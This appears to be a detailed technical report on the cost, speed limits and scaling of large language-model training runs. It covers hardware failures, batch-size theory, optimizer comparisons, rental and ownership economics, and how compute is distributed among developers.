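Llama 3's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% because each copy of the model had only half as many texts to process per update. Fan and colleagues' 2-trillion-parameter model ran at 1,060×10^12 operations per second per chip on 12,288 GB300 chips. That is about 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak and about 21% of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is the fairer comparison because much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers.

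The rows with a fixed batch better show how much sooner a given run would finish with more chips. Doubling the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 made training 1.83 times as fast, so the same run would take 9% more chip-hours. Even very large clusters can run efficiently when nothing is broken. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450×10^12 operations per second per chip on 98,000 H100s, or 46% of the 16-bit peak.

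### Slow chips and uneven work

Every chip has to finish before the next update can begin, so the slowest one determines how long each update takes. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 training jobs from early 2024 at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They simulated how long each job would have taken if all operations of the same kind had run equally fast. Slow workers, or stragglers, made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst jobs wasted 45% of their computing resources.

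The slowdowns often came from uneven pipeline stages or from microbatches with longer texts, which need much more arithmetic for attention. Broken hardware was seldom the cause. Bigger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

In mixtures of experts, chips that hold popular experts have more work than the rest. To test whether this imbalance explained the 10% they lost on larger clusters, Vooturi and colleagues forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens. The loss was about the same, so most of it must have had another cause. Chips that hold popular experts can also run out of memory. When this happens in Fan and colleagues' fastest mode, the software discards the attempt and reruns the batch.

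Stragglers rarely produce an error message, so operators usually see only a drop in utilisation. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns from network congestion. Meta finds the straggler by looking for the chip that spends the least time communicating. The other chips are already waiting when it joins an exchange, so it hardly waits itself.

### Failed chips and restarts

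In ordinary training, one failed chip stops the whole run. *MCCL* cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link lasts five years on average. At that rate, a link fails somewhere in the cluster about every 26 minutes.

| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, reported 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
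| ByteDance, dense model, 2025 | 9,600 | About 12 hours | Up to 97% |
| Meta, reported 2026 | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, estimate for 2026 | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The Llama 3 row covers 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them due to known or suspected hardware faults. The ByteDance figures, from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also include deliberate stops to change the code. A mixture-of-experts model on the same cluster had an incident about every six hours, partly because its newer software needed more fixes.

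Interruptions on Meta's hardware fell from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in its earlier report to 2.3 in the later one. At the later rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 50 minutes. The 18-minute estimate implies nearly three times as many interruptions per server, so a planner might treat it as the pessimistic case.

How long a stop lasts depends on how the fault shows up. After an ordinary chip error, Wan and colleagues' system got a job running again in a minute and a half on average. A job can also hang without any message, and standard software takes at least 30 minutes to time out. The worst faults occur when a chip calculates a wrong number without reporting an error, because the next all-reduce spreads it to every copy of the model. When such errors or other bugs produced invalid numbers, ByteDance needed 71 minutes on average to recover. According to *LLM-PRISM*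 (2026), Google has estimated that silent errors occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

After a failure, operators find the faulty machine, replace it, load the last saved state of the model and repeat the updates made since then. ByteDance keeps a few spare machines running for this purpose. It also removes whole groups of eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty, because a precise diagnosis would keep thousands of chips waiting. Sometimes a restart on the same hardware is enough, as it was for 22.7% of failures in a study of 19 large ByteDance jobs that *Leto* (2026) cites.

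Restarts also take longer on bigger clusters. Just re-establishing the connections between chips took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full recovery took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time, the cluster would train for only 8 of every 18 minutes, which is the 44% in the table.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by continuing to train the other copies of the model while one restarts. With 12 copies, training stops for 3 minutes of each 18-minute cycle, runs on 11 copies for 7 minutes and runs on all 12 for 8 minutes, so the cluster produces 80% of its full output. They tested this at full scale only briefly, but longer trials on 256 chips found no lasting harm to the model.

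The example run would need about 1,280 servers, so at Meta's later failure rate it would stop about three times a day, or about 100 times in 35 days. If every stop took 10 minutes, the run would lose about 17 hours. If it took 34 minutes to get back up to speed each time, as it did for Reflection's Beam, the run would lose about 57 hours.

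## Finding the shortest time a run can take

When Fan and colleagues doubled the number of chips and kept the batch size fixed, training ran 1.83 times as fast. Each further doubling would help less, because the updates still have to run in sequence, as do the layers within each update. A developer can shorten this sequence only by changing the training itself, with more tokens per update or fewer layers.

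### The latency floor

Every step in the chain takes some time even if the arithmetic is negligible, because a chip needs a moment to start a multiplication and the result needs a moment to reach other chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They assume 9 microseconds per step to allow for the network as well. In their model, each layer has two multiplications in a row in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so four steps. (The backward pass also computes the gradients of the parameters, but the next layer doesn't have to wait for those.) This gives a minimum time for any run:

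latency floor = updates × 4 × layers × delay per step

For the example run, the sequential steps take 1.25 million × 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, which is 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes. The run takes 35 days on 10,000 chips, about 670 times as long, so the sequential steps don't yet limit it. Doing the arithmetic in 75 minutes would require 6.7 million H100s at 40% utilisation, but each would get far too little work per update to reach 40%.

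A delay of 9 microseconds is optimistic for present systems. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, recorded about 300,000 exchanges between chips during the fine-tuning of four language models. Chips with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an 8-chip server, waiting for the slowest chip took nearly 40% of the communication time for tensor parallelism. Devraj and colleagues trace 78% of the waiting to small differences in how long the same multiplication takes on different chips, possibly because the chips adjust their clock speeds as they run.

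With a delay of 500 microseconds per step, the example run's floor would be 2.9 days. But the multiplications in these tests took much longer than they would in a run near its floor, and the differences between chips would probably be smaller with shorter multiplications.

### The critical batch size

Of the factors that set the minimum time, the number of updates is the easiest for developers to change. If the example run used batches of 32 million tokens instead of 16 million, it would need half as many updates to process the same text. It would achieve the same result only if each update made twice as much progress.

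The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text, much as a poll is an estimate of public opinion. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but at some point it is accurate enough and the extra tokens are mostly wasted. The critical batch size is roughly where this happens. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a way to calculate it in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), using a quantity they called the noise scale:

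noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here, G is the gradient averaged over all the text, and |G|² is its squared length. Σ describes how the gradients of individual examples vary around that average, and tr(Σ) adds up the variance over all the parameters. When examples disagree strongly about which way to move the parameters, the noise scale is large and a large batch is useful. For a batch of b tokens, McCandlish and colleagues predicted:

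progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / b)

A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the maximum progress per update. A batch ten times as large makes 91% of it, so ten times the computation gives only 1.8 times the progress. Over a whole run, the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1 + batch size / critical batch size. At the critical batch size, a run therefore needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates.

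Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that this formula rests on two strong assumptions. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the step for each parameter separately. It also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly instead of estimating it from the noise scale. They resumed training two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, from various points, ran each batch size for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't raise the loss by more than 0.01. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Estimates from the noise scale were too low by several orders of magnitude.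 When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that grew along with the critical size, the loss ended slightly lower than in the original run, with 43% fewer updates.

### How it grows with data and loss

In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs that used 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. With 100 times as many tokens, a developer could use a batch 10 times as large, but the run would still need 10 times as many updates. The sequential part of training therefore still grows with the data, but more slowly.

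An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) found nearly the same relationship, which Bergsma and colleagues give as 22.91 × tokens^0.47. For the 20 trillion tokens of the example run, this is about 41 million tokens per batch. Epoch AI gives the constant as 17.75, which makes it 32 million. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, rather than twice the minimum, so a batch of 41 million would need fairly little extra data. It would cut the updates to about half a million. But they fitted the formula to a model with 302 million parameters, and the example model has 330 times as many. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the results of Merrill and colleagues, who observed a plateau at 17 million tokens and say they don't know whether their results are compatible with a square-root law.

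McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls. Bergsma and colleagues later found that no single curve relating the critical batch size to the loss fitted models of all sizes. Within one run, it is hard to tell whether the critical batch size depends on the loss or on the amount of data seen, because the loss falls as the model sees more data.

A larger batch sometimes needs less data. Developers now often hold the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. Large batches needed less data than small ones to reach a low loss, though they needed more to reach a high loss, as the older theory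 predicts. In later tests, raising the batch in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million. Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size when they fitted their curves, which may account for some of the effect, since developers normally raise the rate for larger batches.

### How it depends on the optimizer

AdamW treats each parameter on its own. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP use the structure of the whole matrix to which the parameters belong, and in several experiments they coped better with large batches. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) introduces a variant called FOAM and compares it with AdamW on GPT-2 small, an old language model, with 2.49 billion tokens in every run:

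| Batch, tokens | Updates | AdamW, final loss | FOAM, final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4,750 | 3.370 | 3.309 |
| 1 million | About 2,400 | 3.465 | 3.315 |
| 2 million | About 1,200 | 3.956 | 3.364 |

FOAM did slightly better with a quarter of the updates than AdamW did with all of them. The results for the two larger batches each come from a single run.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, training mixture-of-experts models of up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. AdamW got worse as they raised the batch size above 25 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable up to 100 million. The 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon at 50 million tokens per batch than with AdamW at 25 million.

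Large batches are easier for a mixture of experts, however. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets only about 3% of the tokens, or 3 million from a batch of 100 million. Only the shared parts of the model train on the full batch, whereas every parameter of the example model would, because it is dense. If the example model could also use batches of 100 million tokens, it would need only 200,000 updates and its latency floor would be 12 minutes, but Khona and colleagues tested no dense model of that size.

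Smaller experiments give conflicting results on whether Muon keeps its advantage at large batch sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon's saving in data over AdamW doesn't shrink as batches grow. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that the saving narrows at the largest batches on a model with 320 million parameters. For *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), Dang, Wen and Malladi tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind an older method called Shampoo and behind Muon.

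Dang and colleagues also found that large batches may do worse largely because of their updates in the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. When they increased the batch size 16-fold partway through a run, they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the resulting gap in loss over the next 8% of training. If so, better optimizers may be able to raise the critical batch size further.

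### How large a run fits into three months

For very large runs, the sequential steps matter much more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest run that a developer could finish in three months. They assume a dense model with 20 training tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated to be the most efficient ratio. Training compute for a model with N parameters is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N². A model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the compute, and so 100 times the chips to finish in three months. But if the batch size stays the same, each update contains only ten times as much work. Each chip then has a tenth as much work per update, and as models grow, this eventually becomes too little to keep it busy.

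With b tokens per batch and L layers, the number of servers that can work efficiently is about:

usable servers = b × N / (4 × L × d² × m)

Here, d is the side length of the smallest block of a matrix that is worth giving to one server, and m is the smallest number of tokens the server should process at a time. For a server with eight H100s, d is about 26,400 because of the slow links between servers, and m is about 591 because of the chips' memory bandwidth.

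For the example run, this gives about 9,700 servers, or 78,000 chips. At 40% utilisation they would finish in four and a half days, which is a better guide to the shortest practical time than the 75-minute floor. This estimate is still optimistic because it ignores failures and assumes the batch is cut into pieces much shorter than a single text, which ordinary pipelines don't do.

The number of servers, multiplied by the speed of each and the length of the run, has to equal the compute that the model needs. Solving for the compute gives:

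largest efficient run = (1 / 480) × (b / L × C × t / (d² × m))²

C is a server's speed in multiply-adds per second (3.96×10^15 for eight H100s at 16 bits) and t is the length of the run in seconds. With b = 4 million, L = 100 and t = three months, the result is 2×10^28 operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's more detailed simulation gives the same figure, which they define as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

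Beyond this point a developer can still train larger models by buying more chips and accepting low utilisation, until the latency floor itself reaches three months. A run with 20 tokens per parameter has 20N / b updates, so the largest possible model has:

N = b × t / (80 × L × delay)

With the same values and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest model that any number of chips could train in time has about 440 trillion parameters and takes 2×10^31 operations to train.

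### How firm the two limits are

Both limits scale with the square of b / L, the number of tokens per batch divided by the number of layers. If the true ratio is three times higher than assumed, both limits rise ninefold. The first limit also depends on the fourth power of d, so it is very sensitive to the speed of the links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the closed formulas accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

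The example run differs from their assumptions in two ways. Its batches have 160,000 tokens per layer instead of 40,000, and keeping that higher ratio would raise both limits 16-fold. It also trains on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Developers often train smaller models on more text because they are cheaper to use afterwards. For a fixed amount of compute, this means more tokens and so more updates, which lowers both limits tenfold. The two changes nearly cancel out, leaving limits of about 3×10^28 and 4×10^31.

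Extra data also allows larger batches, which recovers some of the lost time. At a given compute, ten times as many tokens per parameter means 3.2 times as many tokens in total. A fixed batch would then need 3.2 times as many updates, but a batch that grows with the square root of the data would need only 1.8 times as many. Bergsma and colleagues found that, at large batch sizes, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less compute and less time to train than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. They assumed, when measuring time, that developers split only the batch among chips. If developers could also run all the work within an update at once, large models trained on little text would finish soonest, though they would use more compute.

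Halving the number of layers would also help, because it quadruples both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that depth grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, because that fits the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Nobody had shown that this was the best shape, and Epoch AI found very little research on how much quality a model loses when it is wider and shallower.

The next table gives results from the full simulation for dense models on H100s. In the baseline, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute.

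| Assumption | Utilisation begins to fall at |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2×10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 |
| NVLink-speed connections between all chips | 4×10^29 |
| Both hardware improvements | 5×10^31 |
| Batch grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3×10^30 |
| Batch grows with the cube root of compute | 3×10^33 |

DeepSeek fitted the formula behind the last row partly to models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic. The row based on Zhang and colleagues' work now has more support, because Bergsma and colleagues found almost the same exponent with a different training setup. The first limit is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. At 2024 rental prices, though, a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars, so funding may limit training runs before parallelism does.

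### Newer hardware and larger runs

Since 2024, NVIDIA has extended its fast links from servers of 8 chips to racks of 72. Treating a rack of 72 GB300s as a single server in the closed formula raises the first limit from 2×10^28 to about 5×10^30. The new limit is surely too high, because the formula assumes that chips inside the rack never wait for one another. The simulation reached only 4×10^29 for H100s even with fast links everywhere.

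Chips inside a rack still spend time waiting on communication. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that communication reached 41% to 58% of the time in some configurations on GB300 racks. It stayed below 10% when the chips split the batch and fetched parameters as they needed them. Devraj and colleagues calculate that a 72-chip rack needs 3.3 times as much bandwidth per chip as standard simulators predict to keep communication below 12% of each update. Going from 72 to 144 chips would add as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth would save. Their results suggest that larger racks raise the limit, but less than in proportion to the number of chips.

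Known runs are still well below the lower limit of 2×10^28 operations. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest, at about 5×10^26 operations, or one-fortieth of that limit. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would reach the limit in late 2027.

The data centers to do it may exist by then. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations, as is commonly estimated, that site could do about 1.4×10^28 operations in three months.

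A developer who reached the limit could also train for longer. Both limits grow with the square of the duration, so extending a run from three months to six would quadruple the first limit to about 8×10^28. Longer runs have already contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But runs rarely last more than six months, because newer chips and methods may make the model out of date before its release.

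## Pricing a run and judging who can afford it

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 8.4 million chip-hours of the example run cost about $17 million. Using more chips shortens the run but hardly changes its cost, since renting 1,000 chips for 350 days costs as much as renting 10,000 for 35. The hourly price varies a lot, though, and in late 2026 it was well above $2.

### Rental prices in late 2026

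EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The index covers smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips and gives more weight to large rentals. The advertised prices are for on-demand use, with no long commitment. Nebius, one of these specialist companies, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

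| Price | Per H100-hour | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $17 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $23 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $30 million |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $38 million |

Anyone renting 10,000 chips is a large customer, so $23 million is the best of these estimates. Newer chips don't lower the cost of the run much. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for a B300, which does the work of about 2.3 H100s at the same utilisation. The run would need 3.7 million B300-hours and cost $35 million, 7% less than on Nebius's H100s.

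A developer also may not find 10,000 chips to rent on demand. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Contracts were still available, at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour per chip in April, but a contract can last much longer than a training run. A developer who had to rent 10,000 chips for a full year at $2.74 an hour would pay $240 million and need them for only a tenth of that time.

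Rents fell for years before they rose. SemiAnalysis's index for the H100, which combines many kinds of rental, dropped from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. That drop would have cut the cost of the example run from $56 million to $23 million. The index barely moved over the following months, but contract prices rose about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. By autumn, H100 rents were 35% higher than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

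### Renting or owning

An owner pays for the chips, network, building, power and staff whether or not a model is training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the largest part, the capital cost, at $6.4 billion for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly $79,000 per H100-equivalent, a unit that compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed.

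If the equipment lasts six years, or 52,560 hours, an owner's costs per chip-hour come to roughly:

- **Capital:** $79,000 / 52,560 = $1.50.
- **Interest:** $0.36, at 8% a year on half the capital, since the owner gradually pays off the loan.
- **Staff:** $0.11, for 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year and look after 10,000 chips.
- **Electricity:** $0.11, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI.

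The total is $2.08, or about $17.5 million for the example run. The interest rate, staffing and electricity price are assumptions, and the capital cost comes from a site with Chinese chips, so a cluster of H100s could cost noticeably more or less. Even so, electricity is a small part of the total, and doubling its price would add less than $1 million.

All the other costs continue while the chips are idle. With these figures, owning is cheaper than renting at $2.74 only if the chips are busy at least about 75% of the time. An owner who trained the example model and then left 10,000 chips idle for the rest of the year would have spent $173 million. Owners who bought before 2026 have done better than they could have expected, because rents have risen as their chips aged. Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% higher, depending on the chip, than they would be if chips lost value evenly over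 six years.

Some of the largest developers rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and for part of its successor. If that money paid for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of the second site, but it may still be well above the market price.

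### The final run, the development effort and the cluster

The published cost of a model can refer to the final training run, all the work that led to it, or the data center. These amounts can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

DeepSeek calculated its 2024 figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covers only the final run, and DeepSeek said it leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips. At the October 2026 hourly price for an H100, the same chip-hours would cost $7.6 million.

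Reflection's 2026 model Beam can be compared with DeepSeek-V3 because it took about as many operations to train. Its 3.2 million chip-hours would cost $30 million at Nebius's on-demand price for a B300. Reflection probably paid less, nearer $19 million if large customers get the same discount on B300s as on H100s. That is still more than three times DeepSeek's figure, even though Beam was trained on much faster chips. The gap comes from higher rents, low utilisation and the lost time included in Reflection's chip-hours.

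Companies rarely say what their leading models cost. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a note about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic had told the note's author that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and took fewer than 10^26 operations. These figures are consistent, since at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for 2×10^25 operations, while 10^26 would cost $140 million. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

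The development effort is harder to price. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of its computing capacity went to research and training and half to serving users. That suggests research and training cost about $8 billion. In 2024, most of the computing for research and training went to experiments rather than final runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers use these experiments to check that a method works before they commit to a long and expensive run.

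If the example run's developer spent at least as much on experiments as on the final run, the computing bill would be at least $46 million. A team copying a published design could probably spend less, while a team trying a new one could spend far more. Buying 10,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's capital cost would cost $790 million, 34 times the rental cost of the final run, but the run would use less than 2% of the cluster's six-year life.

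### How fast the cost falls

The cost of reaching a given capability falls when hardware does more operations per dollar and when better methods need fewer operations. At $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 5×10^17 useful operations per dollar. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so operations per dollar double roughly every two and a half years. Rental prices did not follow this trend in 2026.

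Better methods have probably mattered much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here, k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is how good the training methods are. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

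This estimate is very uncertain because k was estimated from only three families of models. Two give fourfold and fivefold gains a year, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally fast for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

Combined with the 30% gain from hardware, the sixfold gain becomes nearly eightfold a year. At that rate, matching the capability that $23 million buys in late 2026 would cost about $3 million a year later and under $400,000 after two years.

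The largest developers are spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year while chips have improved by 30% a year, spending on the largest runs must have grown three- to fourfold a year. OpenAI's total computing budget is set to triple to $50 billion in 2026, but that includes the cost of serving users.

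The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, but it is a poor measure of the cost of training one. The price of use depends on the model's size, how efficiently the provider runs it and how much profit the provider takes. A developer can even lower this price by spending more on training, for example by training a smaller model on more text.

### Access and performance

When training gets more efficient, more people can build a model of a given capability. The richest developers can also build a better one for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They write a model's performance as

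performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. A given performance needs less investment, and a given investment yields more performance.

They illustrate this with three developers, each with a fixed budget. A large investor is the first to build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves further, a mid-sized company can build one too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, so the developers stay in the same order even as access spreads.

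Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and the changes pull in different directions:

- Large investors keep raising their budgets, which widens their lead.
- They also make many of the improvements themselves and increasingly keep them secret. Some design their own chips.
- On some tasks, better performance eventually stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so smaller developers could catch up.
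- When a developer releases a model's parameters, others can use it without paying for the training.

The evidence for the access effect is strong. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and scores 2.22 on Ho and colleagues' scale, well above GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million two years earlier. Part of this gain comes from using more computing per answer rather than from cheaper training, because the score is for a version that reasons at length before it answers.

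The performance effect also holds, but the lead it gives is fairly short. In Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points, while better methods alone add 0.297 points a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore reach the leader's present level in about 16 months without raising its budget. It would take seven months if methods cut the compute needed 50-fold a year, and it would never catch up if methods didn't improve at all, which is the bottom of the range.

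Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would be worth a 13-month lead. This figure is second-hand, but Ho and colleagues' numbers give a similar result. Sixteen times the compute is worth 0.47 points, and the leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, so the lead would be about 10 months. The Institute for Progress also estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of the 13 months through distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. Pilz and colleagues leave distillation out of their basic argument because they assume that everyone depends on models they trained themselves.

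Compute also doesn't guarantee the top score. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but Grok 4 scored 2.51, below GPT-5's 2.65. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09.

### Counting models above 10^25 operations

The number of very large models is another test of the access effect. At $2.74 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s costs about $19 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $190 million. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report about 30 by April 2025, two of them above 10^26. They forecast how many there will be by the end of 2028:

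| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In a separate projection, Epoch AI expects over 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

To make their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that the world's AI computing grows about fourfold a year. They allocate 40% of that computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

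The 40% share assumed for training may be too high. If OpenAI still uses most of its research computing for experiments, its final runs use less than a quarter of its total. But with computing growing fourfold a year, assuming 25% instead would push the forecast date back by only about four months. A bigger risk is that developers stop making final runs larger. The data end in 2023, before companies began to put much more of their computing into reasoning and other later stages of training.

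Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 through 2028. This would fit Pilz and colleagues' argument that a fixed amount of compute becomes common while the leading group stays small, but the forecast follows largely from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They assign each tenfold size class about ten times the total compute of the class below, so the number of models is about the same in every class and every year.

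None of these figures is a count of developers, and one company can release many models. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it searched exhaustively at only seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It also checked test scores for large models from less well-known developers. The counts understate how far capabilities have spread, because a developer with better methods can match GPT-4 with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

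### Who holds the chips

Most AI computing belongs to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that use the chips are partly different ones. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
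| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million chips in operation worldwide. OpenAI could have carried out 170 copies of the example run at once, each on 10,000 chips.

The largest developers' share of the world's computing could grow quickly. If the top two had 20% and quadrupled their own computing every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI, the source of this example, doubts that such growth can last. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year, and once the leaders use most of the supply, they can't grow much faster than the supply.

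China's largest sites are much smaller than America's. According to a November 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the world's largest site had in August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

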